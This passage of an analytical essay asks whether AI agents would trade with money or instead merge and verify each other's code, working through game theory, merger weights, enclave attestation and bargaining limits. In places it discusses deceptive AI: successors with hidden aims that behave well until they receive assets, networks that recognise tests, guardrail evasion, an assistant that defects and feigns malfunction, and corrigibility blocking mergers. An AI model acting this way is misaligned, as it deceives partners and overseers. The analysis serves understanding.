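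A merger might also secure agreements that payments can't. Suppose A would win a war against B with probability 0.9, and the war would badly damage both. They could avoid this damage by drawing lots, with a 90% chance that A takes control. But if A loses the draw, it can attack anyway, so B would have to win both the draw and the war to keep control of its own assets, and its chance of doing so falls from 10% to 1%. B could surrender in exchange for compensation, but A could seize the compensation once it was in control. If they merge, neither is left to break the agreement, and B's goals keep whatever weight they have in the merged agent's goal.

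In Dai's variant for minds that cannot merge, each mind rewrites itself under a third party's supervision, so the method cannot work once only two blocs remain. It might stall even with three blocs, A, B and C. If A and B wanted to merge, C would have to supervise a merger that would leave it facing a much larger rival, and it might refuse or falsely report that one of them had cheated. Joint construction avoids this problem because A and B do the checking themselves.

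Even if merging stopped at two blocs, A and B, they would have little use for a currency. A token is useful to a seller who wants to buy from somebody else, but A could only spend a token from B with B, so it would just record what B owed.

### Why a weighted sum

Dai took it for granted that the successor would add up the two utility functions. The usual justification is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, in work on how a society should weigh the interests of its members. Applied to a merger, it makes three assumptions. A, B and the successor all maximize expected utility. They all assign the same probabilities to events. And the successor respects any preference that A and B share, so if both are indifferent between two options, it is indifferent too, and if both prefer one, so does the successor. Its utility function must then be

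*U* = *w*<sub>A</sub>*U*<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub>*U*<sub>B</sub>,

apart from a constant that makes no difference to its choices. Neither weight can be negative.

Other formulas fail because they can lead the successor to choose an option that both original agents like less. For example, a successor might multiply the two utilities for fairness, to avoid outcomes that leave one side with nothing. Suppose outcome X gives A 10 and B 0, Y gives A 0 and B 10, and Z gives each of them 4. A coin toss between X and Y is worth 5 to each on average, so both prefer it to Z. But the product is 0 for both X and Y, so the successor values the coin toss at 0 and Z at 16, and it chooses Z. A weighted sum with equal weights of 0.5 gives 5 for the coin toss and 4 for Z, so a successor using it would choose the coin toss.

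The proof extends this reasoning to all options. Because the successor is indifferent whenever both agents are, its expected utility can depend only on theirs. Mixing two lotteries in some proportion also mixes everyone's expected utilities in that proportion. Only a weighted sum of the two agents' expected utilities, with or without a constant, always preserves such mixtures.

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine what the weights should be. The weights also have no meaning until A and B fix the scales of their utility functions, because an agent that doubles all its utilities makes the same choices as before but counts twice as much in the sum.

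### The same division from a merger and a market

Suppose two agents have 100 units of compute and 100 units of energy between them. Agent 1's work depends mostly on compute and agent 2's mostly on energy. If *c* and *e* are the amounts an agent has, their utilities are

*u*<sub>1</sub> = 0.8 ln *c* + 0.2 ln *e*

*u*<sub>2</sub> = 0.2 ln *c* + 0.8 ln *e*.

The logarithm (ln) means that each extra unit is worth less than the one before it.

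Suppose they merge with a weight of 0.6 for agent 1 and 0.4 for agent 2. In the combined function, compute used for agent 1's goals has a coefficient of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and compute used for agent 2's goals has a coefficient of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. An extra unit is worth its coefficient divided by the amount already in use, so the merged agent does best when

0.48/*c* = 0.08/(100 − *c*).

This gives *c* = 85.7. The same calculation for energy, with coefficients of 0.12 and 0.32, gives 27.3 units for agent 1's goals. Agent 2's goals get the remaining 14.3 units of compute and 72.7 units of energy.

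Suppose the agents don't merge. Agent 1 owns 60 units of each resource, agent 2 owns 40 of each, and they trade at market prices. With these utility functions, an agent spends a fixed share of its wealth on each resource, whatever the price. If total wealth is 1, agent 1 spends 80% of its 0.6 on compute, which is 0.48, and agent 2 spends 20% of its 0.4, which is 0.08. Agent 1 therefore ends up with 0.48/0.56 of the compute, or 85.7 units, and by the same reasoning 27.3 units of energy.

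Trading in the market leads to the same division of resources as merging. Agent 1 trades 32.7 units of energy for 25.7 units of compute, or about 1.27 units of energy per unit of compute. This leaves agent 1 as well off as if it had 68.2 units of each resource instead of 60, and agent 2 as well off as if it had 52.5 instead of 40.

The match holds at any weight, as long as agent 1's weight equals its share of the wealth:

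| Agent 1's weight or share of wealth | Compute for agent 1's goals | Energy for agent 1's goals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50.0 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 80.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.6 | 85.7 | 27.3 |
| 0.8 | 94.1 | 50.0 |

This is a special case of a 1960 result by the economist Takashi Negishi. Under standard conditions, which include diminishing returns and buyers too small to influence prices, a market equilibrium always maximizes some weighted sum of the participants' utilities. An agent's weight is larger the less it would gain from one more unit of wealth, so among agents with similar goals, richer ones get larger weights. In the example, the weights exactly equal the wealth shares because of the logarithms and because each agent's coefficients add up to 1.

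A merger removes the payments between AIs but keeps the inequality behind them. The weights in the combined goal reflect what each AI owned beforehand, so prior wealth would still matter a great deal even if merging replaced money entirely. An AI with 60% of the resources would be unlikely to accept a merger that treated it as an equal in every respect, and a poor AI doesn't become influential by joining one.

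A market with many traders sets prices, which determine what each agent's property is worth. Two agents that merge must instead agree on how much weight each one's utility function gets. In the example, agent 1 does better by merging than by keeping its 60 units of each resource if its weight is above about 0.49, and agent 2 does better than with its 40 units if agent 1's weight is below about 0.73. Any weight in between benefits both, so they must bargain. Agent 1 could also try to cheat by reporting a utility function with all its numbers doubled. With nominal weights of 0.6 and 0.4, agent 1's true weight would then be 0.75, and agent 2 would be worse off than if it had never merged.

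The merged agent can use its members' compute and energy, but not tokens that had value only because other agents accepted them. If everybody expects a merger that includes all possible trading partners, the token has a known final round, so by the earlier argument nobody should accept it even before the merger. An AI with large balances would have to spend them before the others expected a merger, or persuade the others to count them towards its weight in the combined goal. AIs with few tokens would have no obvious reason to agree.

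### When the weights leave the division open

In the example, each additional unit of a resource is worth less to an agent the more it already has, so a merged agent gives some to both sides. An AI that only wants as many paperclips as possible has no such diminishing returns, because it values its millionth paperclip as much as its first.

Suppose agent 1 wants paperclips, agent 2 wants staples, and there are 100 units of steel, each enough for one paperclip or one staple. A merged agent that weights these goals 0.6 and 0.4 makes 100 paperclips and no staples, and reversing the weights makes it produce only staples. At 0.5 each, it is indifferent between all divisions of the steel. No pair of weights makes it choose 60 paperclips and 40 staples in particular, although two separate agents with 60 and 40 units of steel would produce that result.

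The agents could add a rule that the successor must use 60 units of steel for paperclips. This looks a lot like property, since it reserves a share of the resources for one party's purposes. Alternatively, they could draw lots before building the successor, with a 60% chance that it cares only about paperclips and a 40% chance that it cares only about staples. On average, agent 1 would get 60 paperclips and agent 2 would get 40 staples, the same as if they had split the steel 60/40.

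Dai had noticed a sharper version of the problem within two months of his original proposal. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), he imagined an AI that gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and another that gets 1 if at least 60% becomes staples. At most one of them can succeed, and they could both fail, for instance by fighting a destructive war or by converting half the universe each.

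With equal weights, the merged AI would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed. If it had an 80% chance of reaching the paperclip target and a 79% chance of reaching the staple target, it would pursue paperclips, and the staple AI would get nothing. The staple AI would foresee this and refuse to merge. It would accept a fair coin toss between the two goals, which gives it a 39.5% chance of success. But a standard merged AI, which maximizes expected utility, would have no reason to toss the coin, because a coin toss between two options never has higher expected utility than the better option.

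Dai concluded that two AIs that are rational in the standard sense may be willing to merge only into one that isn't. This seems a little too strong for the paperclip and staple case, because the AIs can toss the coin before they build the successor and then give it only the winning goal. The successor would then also be rational in the standard sense. The AIs need a way to stop the loser from withdrawing after the toss, perhaps by first handing their assets to a machine that tosses the coin and builds the successor.

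Other goals are hard to combine because they depend on who achieves them. An AI might want to make paperclips itself and place no value on paperclips that another agent makes. If it doesn't regard the successor as itself, the merger offers it nothing, no matter how much weight the successor gives its goal. It could still benefit from trade, for example by buying steel to make its own paperclips.

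### Agents that disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that A and B agree on how likely everything is. In his first message, Dai suggested that a merged AI could average its makers' probabilities as well as their utilities, but he soon found a case where this fails.

Two AIs find a safe with a combination lock. Each try costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best alternative use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. If they stay separate, each expects a try to be worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2, so both try. An AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a probability of 0.45. A try would then be worth only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, so it would keep the money. Each of the original AIs thinks keeping the money is a mistake, so it refuses to merge.

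Critch, whose proof-searching programs are described above, later worked out how a merged agent must choose plans if its makers, A and B, have different beliefs and neither is to lose out unnecessarily. The agent should judge how well a plan serves A by A's beliefs and how well it serves B by B's, rather than average their beliefs. The weight it gives to each maker's goals then changes as it learns about the world.

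The derivation is short. Before anything happens, the merged agent chooses the plan that maximizes

*w*<sub>A</sub>E<sub>A</sub>[*U*<sub>A</sub>] + *w*<sub>B</sub>E<sub>B</sub>[*U*<sub>B</sub>],

where E<sub>A</sub> and E<sub>B</sub> are averages calculated with A's and B's probabilities. Consider the part of the plan that covers what to do after some event *o*. It only affects the outcome if *o* happens, so it enters A's average multiplied by *P*<sub>A</sub>(*o*), the probability that A gave the event, and B's average multiplied by *P*<sub>B</sub>(*o*). Once *o* has happened, the merged agent therefore acts as if A's weight were *w*<sub>A</sub>*P*<sub>A</sub>(*o*) and B's were *w*<sub>B</sub>*P*<sub>B</sub>(*o*).

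Suppose the weights start out equal, and A thought the event 90% likely while B thought it 50% likely. If it happens, the new weights are in the ratio

0.5 × 0.9 : 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45 : 0.25,

or about 0.64 for A and 0.36 for B. If it doesn't happen, the ratio is 0.05 to 0.25, so A's weight falls to about 0.17 and B's rises to 0.83. Both AIs like this arrangement. By its own probabilities, A expects an average weight of about 0.60, and so does B. Each thinks it is getting the better of the other, as people usually do when they make a bet.

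If A and B have the goals of agents 1 and 2 in the compute and energy example, the merged agent initially plans to give A's goals 80 units of compute and 20 of energy. Those goals get 87.8 and 31.0 if the event happens, and 44.4 and 4.8 if it doesn't. Two separate agents with equal wealth would end up with the same amounts if they could bet freely on the event before trading, so the parallel between weights and wealth still holds when the agents disagree. A would stake 90% of its wealth on the event and B 50%, so A would hold 0.9/1.4, or 64%, of all wealth if it happened.

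A successor of this kind could also try both combinations on the safe, paying for each attempt with the dollar brought by the AI that guessed it, and use the contents for whichever AI was right. Each AI would then expect 2.7 by its own beliefs, the same as without a merger.

The weights can change drastically over time. If A and B start with equal weights and ten independent events like the one above all happen, A's weight ends up about 357 times B's. B would have agreed to this because it thought there was less than one chance in a thousand that all ten would happen. The successor would not want to restore the balance, and B would no longer exist to ask for it. An AI that trades instead of merging can also lose its wealth through bad predictions, but it can notice its losses and stop betting.

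### Systems without a utility function

If AI systems have no explicit utility functions to average, the second step of the merger seems to have nothing to work with.

But a successor can embody a compromise without anyone writing down the goals behind it. A and B could train a new system together. They would each score every action it considers, and training would reward it according to the weighted average of their scores. This doesn't require knowing where the goals are in either network. However, the scores must be on a common scale, which brings back the incentive to exaggerate. The new system might also learn something other than what the scores were meant to teach it. People who train language models to follow human ratings already have this second problem, even with only one set of goals.

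Another reply is that even if most AIs can't separate their goals from the rest of their parameters, some designs might allow it. If merging is a big advantage, these designs should outcompete others and become more common. But this depends on such AIs being nearly as capable as other AIs and on the gains from merging outweighing any remaining gap in capability, and nobody has established either.

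There may also be goals that no utility function describes. Dai himself had argued earlier that intelligence is more than optimization, and gave answering philosophical questions as an example of a goal that a utility function might not capture. He suggested that an AI might satisfy such goals first, after which its work on the remaining ones could count as optimization. But satisfying them could take a while, and the AI would presumably want to trade in the meantime.

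### What a common goal does not provide

Hanson has objected to Dai's argument, saying that agents with perfectly matching values can still coordinate badly. Suppose a hiker is lost in one of two valleys, and two robots care only about finding the hiker. If they can't communicate, neither knows which valley the other will search. If each picks one at random, they will both search the same valley half the time.

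Dai argues that most coordination costs among humans come from conflicting goals. If everyone in a large company wanted exactly what the owners wanted, most of its agency costs would disappear. This seems plausible for supervision costs. But a company also has to find out what each department can do and decide what it should do next, which is hard even when everyone shares the same goals.

How much the objection matters for a merger depends on what the successor is like. If it is a single program in one building, it can send one robot to each valley. If it consists of thousands of copies on different continents, each copy has information the others lack, and they have to share it somehow. Prices are one way to do this, even among copies with the same goal.

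### A merger is hard to undo

AI systems that merge can't later back out, because they have shut themselves down. Contracts and payments are less final, since a contract can expire and an AI that regrets a purchase still has the rest of its money.

A cautious AI should demand stronger proof before merging than before trading. Suppose that A can get 100 by trading with B for the rest of its existence, or 110 by merging if the successor has the agreed goals. If the successor ignores A's goals, A gets 0. Merging is then worthwhile only if A is at least 100/110, or about 91%, sure of the successor. If the gain were 1% instead of 10%, A would have to be about 99% sure. In trade, A could discover that B was a cheat after losing a deal or two and stop dealing with it.

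The parties could transfer their assets gradually and watch how the successor behaves. This would catch honest mistakes in its design, but a successor with a hidden aim could behave well until it had received all the assets.

Even a successor with exactly the right goals may not give A what A expected. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes how this could happen to AIs that blend their goals but remain separate. (An AGI is an artificial general intelligence, and the orthogonality thesis claims that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal.) In the paper's story, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance. To make it binding, each changes its utility function to weight paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful third AGI that loves thumbtacks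 and hates paperclips, and it threatens them with war unless they adopt its goals.

Suppose the allies would be left with 10 paperclips and 10 thumbtacks if they fought, while the three AGIs would make 40 thumbtacks and no paperclips if the allies gave in. Under the allies' blended goal, fighting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 and giving in is worth 0.5 × 40 = 20. So they give in, and the former paperclip maximizer helps bring about an outcome with no paperclips. With its original goal, it would have fought, because 10 paperclips are better than none.

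A merged agent with equal weights would make the same choice. The weights determine how much paperclips count in each decision, but they don't guarantee that any will be made. A paperclip maximizer that stayed separate and traded would still control its own steel and could refuse to use it for anything but paperclips. For agents that expect surprises, owning resources therefore has an advantage over having a weight in a combined goal.

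Miller and colleagues suggest that when the paperclip maximizer first changes its goal, it should also make itself unwilling to accept any later change that would be worse according to its original goal. The parties to a merger could build a similar safeguard into their successor, although every such rule makes it harder for the successor to bargain well with agents it meets later.

### Changing goals to earn trust

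Miller and colleagues argue that an agent may have reason to change its own goals because other agents may respond to the goals themselves. If only its behaviour mattered, a paperclip maximizer could adopt whatever behaviour led to the most paperclips and keep its goal. But suppose an AGI promises Alice a reward for a favour. Once she has done it, the AGI has no reason to keep its promise, and if Alice can foresee this, she won't help. If the AGI can visibly change itself so that it would hate to break its word, she will help. The change gets the AGI more of what it originally wanted, but only if others can see at least part of its utility function.

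This does much of what a merger does without requiring one agent to take over from the others. It also lets agents trade influence over their future choices. An agent that values paperclips can give thumbtacks some weight in its own goals in return for a partner giving weight to paperclips. Miller and colleagues call this a "conservation of preferences", since the weight that one agent takes away from paperclips reappears in another.

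This kind of trust has its own problems. An AGI might change its goals sincerely but first hide a virus that will later change them back. Both its partners and the AGI itself have to look for such a virus, because the AGI now wants to keep its new goals and can't be sure what its former self did. Partners would also be less willing to trust an agent that changes its goals easily, since it might do so again.

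An agent can also be worse off when others know that it is honest. In another example from the paper, an AGI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, but if they can't tell which it is, they only raid the fields. An AGI that can't lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever this is true, so the attackers can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If the AGI loses 10 when the castle is destroyed and 1 when the fields are raided, an honest AGI loses 5 on average, while one that everybody knows to be a liar always loses 1. Some agents would therefore have good reasons to keep their goals and knowledge private, which they couldn't do while merging.

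Miller and colleagues also consider what happens when many AGIs compete so fiercely that any small disadvantage is fatal. If allies prefer an agent that gives 51% of its weight to loyalty over one that gives 50%, each agent has to give loyalty more weight than its rivals do, until all of them have given up nearly everything they originally wanted and have almost the same goals. One condition for this outcome is that the AGIs don't coordinate to reduce the competition. The outcome is therefore a poor forecast for agents that can merge, because they would all have preferred to merge before giving up so much.

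### AIs that humans can still change

*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* raises a problem with merging AI systems that are under human control. Some safety researchers want to make AI systems *corrigible*, which here means that humans can shut down or modify the system and any successor it builds. Suppose A is corrigible, B is not, and they consider building a joint successor. If A's developers can modify the successor, they could later reduce the weight it gives to B's goal, so B won't agree to the merger. If they can't, A would be helping to create a successor outside human control, which a corrigible system should refuse to do. Even two corrigible systems may be unable to merge if they answer to different people.

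In that post, Dai worried that if merging is a large advantage, systems that can't merge will lose out to those that can. He therefore thought that a safety method meant to keep AIs competitive would also have to preserve their ability to coordinate. Today, companies own the computers that AI systems run on and can retrain those systems, so the systems have no assets of their own to bring into a merger and can't promise that their goals will last. They can still use money to trade on their owners' behalf, because a seller who has been paid doesn't need to care how the buyer's developers later change it.

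## What verification, bargaining and money itself cost

A seller that accepts money from an AI system has to trust the money, but it doesn't have to study the buyer's code. Agents that read each other's programs or build a joint successor can do without payments, but only if they can find out what another AI system will do. Whether AI systems would keep using money depends largely on whether trust in money or trust in another system's behavior takes fewer resources to establish.

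### Proving which program is running

An agent could show its partner a cooperative program and run a different one, or run the program it showed and replace it later. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) mentions both possibilities as limits on cooperation through shared code.

The main technical remedy is *remote attestation*. It relies on a secure enclave, a part of a computer that runs a program in isolation from everything else on the machine. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a paper on identity standards for AI agents, a distant party can get cryptographic proof that an agent in an enclave is running specific, unmodified code. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe how this works:

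1. When the program loads, the enclave computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The program produces an answer and computes a second hash, which covers the question and the answer.
3. The hardware signs both hashes with a key that the program's owner can't use.
4. The partner checks the signature, compares the first hash with that of the program it expected, and compares the second with the messages it saw.

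Jin and colleagues built such a system for agents whose answers pass through a guardrail, a program that screens them for unsafe or false content. It detected every kind of cheating they simulated, including altered guardrail code and altered answers. The enclave made the agents about 34% slower on average. Each certificate took about 100 milliseconds to produce and 5 to check. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much, mainly because the guardrail and everything it needs to run must fit in the enclave's memory. The cheaper server was very small, though, so the ratio would probably be lower for an AI system that needs expensive hardware anyway.

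The partner also has to trust whoever made the enclave. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of the evidence depends on the enclave's design, an up-to-date list of approved programs and the hardware vendor. In 2025, researchers disclosed practical attacks on enclaves. These attacks require physical access to the machine, so guarded data centres resist them better, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes. But guards don't keep out the machine's owner, so B still has reason to worry if A runs on hardware that A controls, and the two may prefer to run on a third party's computers.

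### What a certificate leaves open

Attestation works best for simple programs. If a certificate shows that A is running a ten-line program that cooperates with copies of itself, B can read it and work out what A will do. But if A is running a neural network, the certificate gives B only the network's fingerprint, which B can't use to predict its behaviour. Even with all the parameters, B might be no more able to predict what A will do than someone trying to predict a person's actions from a brain scan.

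The certificate would still help if B had already tested the network, because B could be sure that it was dealing with the same system. This makes tests more valuable but not more thorough, and a network that can recognise a test might behave differently outside it.

In Jin and colleagues' system, the enclave certified only the guardrail. The developer's instructions to the agent stayed secret, and the language model ran elsewhere. One guardrail caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test. Because its code was public, a dishonest developer could also search for harmful answers that would get past it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against treating proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

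Other recent papers propose certifying more than the program. According to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model, and even verified hardware is not enough without evidence about the agent's capabilities. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes certifying whether an agent's observed actions stay within its authorised job. This suits an employer supervising an agent, but it gives less protection against a partner that behaves well for years and then cheats once on something large, because the evidence comes only after the damage is done.

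### When looking inside a partner has a price

Kovařík and colleagues study what happens when one player can simulate another for a fee. In their example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering an AI investment assistant from a company called Bobble. If the assistant cooperates, it earns $50,000 in profit, which Alice and Bobble split equally. If it defects, it takes the whole $150,000 and pretends to have malfunctioned. Alice expects Bobble to defect, so she keeps her savings in the bank.

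Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant and learn what it will do. If she always did this, Bobble would always cooperate, so she could save the fee by not checking. But if she never checked, Bobble would defect. So in the equilibrium where they do business, both act partly at random.

Let *q* be the probability that Bobble defects. In thousands of dollars, trusting Bobble blindly is worth 25(1 − *q*) − 100*q* to Alice. If she simulates first and hires Bobble only when the result is good, she gets 25(1 − *q*) − 7. The two are equal when *q* is 7%. Bobble gets 25 by cooperating, or 150 by defecting if Alice trusts it blindly. These are equal on average if she trusts blindly one time in six and simulates the other five. Alice then expects to gain $16,250 and Bobble $25,000, compared with nothing for either if she keeps her money in the bank. In about 1.2% of cases, Bobble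 defects when she hasn't simulated it, and she loses everything.

If simulation became cheaper, Alice would check just as often, because simulating five times in six keeps Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. At $1,000, Bobble would defect only 1% of the time, and Alice's expected gain would rise to $23,750. Above $20,000, the fee would use up all her gains and she would be better off walking away.

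Bobble could also post a deposit like those in smart contracts. The deposit would have to exceed the extra $125,000 that Bobble gains by defecting against someone who trusts it blindly. If tying up $125,000 for a year costs Bobble 5%, that comes to $6,250, a little less than the cost of one simulation. Nobody would have to inspect the program, but somebody would have to investigate what the assistant did and decide whether it had really malfunctioned.

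Kovařík and colleagues prove that if lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation, and one player can simulate the other using few enough resources, there is an equilibrium in which both are better off than without simulation. In other situations, simulation can harm both players. Suppose two partners could each gain 100 from a joint business, but the second must then protect its profit with a password. If the first can simulate the second's choice of password, it can steal the money. The second foresees this and refuses to start the business. An AI that pays with digital tokens has the same problem, since it needs to keep the key to its funds secret from partners that want to examine it. It could perhaps keep the key in separate hardware, but then its partners couldn't verify everything it controls.

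### How many deals repay a check

The next calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate how the cost of verification compares with that of payment. Suppose it costs 100 to check a partner thoroughly, and that this saves 0.5 on every later deal because the two can drop payments and other safeguards. After *n* deals, they have saved 0.5*n*, so the check pays for itself if

0.5*n* > 100, that is, *n* > 200.

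Two AIs would reach this point in under four minutes if they made a deal every second, but would need two centuries if they made one a year. Verification is therefore more worthwhile for AIs that deal rapidly with the same partner.

The cost also grows quickly with the number of possible partners. A group of 1,000 agents contains

1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500

pairs. Checking each pair once would cost nearly 50 million, or twice that if both sides have to inspect each other. A seller that takes payment only needs to check the token, whoever the buyer is.

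This comparison makes money look better than it is, because a token protects only the seller. The buyer still has to judge whether the seller will deliver. Paying in instalments reduces the risk, since a dishonest seller can then steal only a small part of the price. But instalments don't help much with work whose flaws show up later, such as software with a hidden back door.

Shared standards could reduce the cost of verification much more. If each of the 1,000 agents goes through one inspection that all the others trust, 1,000 inspections are enough and the total cost falls to 100,000. Some of the technical groundwork exists. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) cites a general design for remote attestation from 2023 and a common certificate format from 2025, both published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The agents could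 also build a joint successor that each of them would check once, which again takes 1,000 checks, although each agent might want to spend far more than 100 on its check before handing over everything it owns.

But a common certificate format standardizes only how agents report which program they run. Someone still has to find out what the program does, and others have to trust that inspector. The inspection may also go out of date. If developers retrain their agents every month and each new version needs a new inspection, the 200 deals have to happen within a month.

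Delegation also makes verification harder. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a system that verifies an agent's model, tools and instructions before the agent runs. The system is designed for agents from different organisations and has been tested only in simulation. It does not repeat the check for agents that receive the request later. If A inspects B and B passes the work to C, A knows nothing about C. With payments, B can hire C at its own risk, and A can refuse to pay B if the work is bad.

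### Choosing a deal and keeping it

Verification can show that an agent will keep a promise, but the agents first have to decide what to promise. Economists usually treat these as separate problems, called enforcement and bargaining.

Dai has argued that enforcement is a larger problem than bargaining among humans. In his view, better bargaining wouldn't remove the agency costs of large companies, because nobody could enforce an agreement to stop shirking and fighting over departmental power. Nor would it stop universities from rewarding academics for publishing papers, which are easy to count, because universities couldn't enforce an agreement to reward work on the most important problems instead.

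Verification is often easy when bargaining is hard. A married couple arguing over who should wash the dishes can easily see whether the dishes are clean, but they disagree about how to share the work. Dai suggests that one way bargaining might become easier for AI systems with readable utility functions is to use a formal rule that calculates a fair deal from both parties' functions. This works only if the parties supply their real utility functions, and each can usually get a better deal by exaggerating.

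### Gains that honest contracts can't capture

Exaggeration can reduce the gains from trade even when the agents have money and binding contracts. Suppose B owns a dataset that A would like to buy. Let *b* be the dataset's value to A and *s* its value to B. Each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the other, and each agent knows only its own. A sale creates a gain of *b* − *s* whenever *b* is larger, which happens half the time. If A and B traded in all those cases, the average gain per meeting would be 1/6.

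The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure can achieve this if both agents take part voluntarily and no outsider subsidises the trade. A procedure can complete every worthwhile trade only if the agents reveal their values truthfully. But A will be tempted to understate its value, and B to overstate its own, unless each receives, on average, the whole gain from the trade. Each would therefore have to expect at least 1/6, or 2/6 between them, but the trade creates only 1/6 on average.

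The best they can do in this example is surprisingly simple. A makes an offer and B names an asking price at the same time. If the offer is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, A offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12 and B asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4. They therefore trade only if

*b* − *s* ≥ 1/4.

For example, if the dataset is worth 0.7 to A and 0.5 to B, A offers 0.55 and B asks for about 0.58, so no sale takes place, although both would have gained at a price of 0.6. Overall, the agents miss about 44% of worthwhile trades. Those are the trades with the smallest gains, so the average gain is still about 84% of the maximum possible (9/64 out of 1/6).

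No procedure can raise this figure without changing the assumptions, and greater intelligence doesn't change them. A more intelligent buyer might be more skilful at offering less than the item is worth to it, but it would still have a reason to do so. This problem affects money as well as its alternatives, because a currency lets agents pay any price they agree on but doesn't help them agree.

AI systems might avoid the loss by proving their values to each other. They could both inspect a small program, run it in an enclave, and let it read the relevant parts of their code. The program would complete every trade in which *b* exceeds *s*, at the midpoint of the two values, and reveal nothing if there was no trade. In the example, A would buy the dataset for 0.6 and each agent would gain 0.1. According to *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), researchers have proposed ways for agents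 from different organisations to check each other's enclaves without leaking sensitive data.

The program would need access to what the agents really want, though, not just what they report. There may be no part of a neural network that shows how much it values a dataset. An AI could also build a separate agent that really does value the dataset at only 0.6 and send it to negotiate, and that agent's code would pass inspection. B would then need to examine the AI that built the agent, and that AI might refuse for other reasons.

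Even asking for an inspection can reveal information. Suppose A has a secret weapon that would help it win a war, so it wants a larger share of any settlement. If A reveals the weapon, B can prepare a defence and remove A's advantage. B could promise A a larger share if a sealed inspection confirms that the weapon exists. But when A asks for the inspection, B learns that there may be something to defend against.

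### Drawing merger weights by lot

Two AIs that want to merge have to bargain over the weights in their combined goal. If each AI values every unit of a resource equally, as the paperclip and staple makers did, fixed weights can leave one of them with nothing, so they may do better to draw lots before they build their successor.

One proposal extends this lottery to cases in which each possible successor gives some weight to both founders. The founders agree on a probability for each pair of weights, draw one pair at random using those probabilities, and build the successor with it.

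But lotteries are wasteful when each extra unit of a resource is worth less than the one before. In the earlier example with compute and energy, equal weights leave each founder as well off as if it had about 60.6 units of each resource. If they instead toss a coin to decide whether agent 1's weight is 0.2 or 0.8, each founder is only as well off as with about 52.0 units of each. The proposal still works here, because the founders can put all the probability on equal weights, but they gain nothing from the lottery.

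The founders also have to agree on the odds. A might insist on 70% because it contributes more, or because it could destroy half of what B values if B refused. The line between bargaining and extortion is hard to draw exactly, and no formula for fair weights or odds has settled the question. Agents that trade at market prices can often avoid this argument by switching partners, but that isn't possible for two agents with no other partners, whether they plan to merge or to pay each other.

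### What money needs in order to work

A token also has costs, beginning with the need for others to accept it. In the circle of three agents, a seller that was sure of this needed a chance *δ* of another round with 5*δ* ≥ 2. If the next seller accepts the token only with probability *q*, and the token is worthless after a refusal, the condition becomes

5*δq* ≥ 2.

With *δ* at 0.8, this requires at least a 50% chance that the next seller will accept it. A new currency would therefore need many agents to adopt it together, so AI systems might start with a currency that people already accept, or with a claim on something nearly all AI systems want, such as computing time.

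The agents also need a ledger that shows who owns what. Since software is easy to copy, the ledger has to prevent an agent from spending the same token twice. Maintaining it takes resources, and a deal with a total gain of 0.5 isn't worth making if recording the payment costs 0.6. Agents could record only the net result of many small deals at the end of the day, but until then they would be giving each other credit and would again have to decide whom to trust.

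If 1,000 agents use one ledger, each has to trust it, so a currency involves about as many checks as a joint successor. The checks are probably much easier, because the rules for transferring balances can be short enough to read in full. A mistake would also do less damage, because an agent would lose its balance to a faulty ledger but could lose everything it had to a faulty successor.

Finally, agents must be able to keep what they earn, and AI systems can't rely on this under present law. In a podcast interview with Filan, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib considers an AI model with coins in a digital wallet. The law doesn't forbid the head of the company that owns the model from taking the coins, because by default they already belong to the company. A seller that knows this may still accept payment from the model, but the model has little reason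 to accept payment from others.

### Payments that the payer can take back

Even a perfect ledger can't make money worth having if a stronger party can seize it. In the war described in the discussion of mergers, A would win with a probability of 90%. Dai's version gives the war a cost of $1 trillion for each side. Suppose also that the winner would control assets worth $20 trillion. In trillions, A then expects

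0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17

from the war, and B expects 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1. They would waste 2 by fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that left B with between 1 and 3.

An offer of $2 trillion to surrender is worth nothing to B, because A could seize the money afterward. B does better by fighting for an expected $1 trillion. Both sides know the odds and the costs, so hidden information doesn't cause this failure to agree.

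Instalments don't solve the problem either. If B surrenders its territory in ten stages and is paid at each one, A gets stronger every time and may be able to take back the earlier payments before the last stage. The compensation would have to be held somewhere A couldn't reach, perhaps by a third power strong enough to protect it.

Ordinary purchases carry much less of this risk. If A buys an hour of computing time from B, both are about as powerful afterwards as before, and B can stop selling if A doesn't pay. Money is therefore better suited to trades that don't change the balance of power than to settlements that decide who will hold power.

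### Contract and property rights for AI systems

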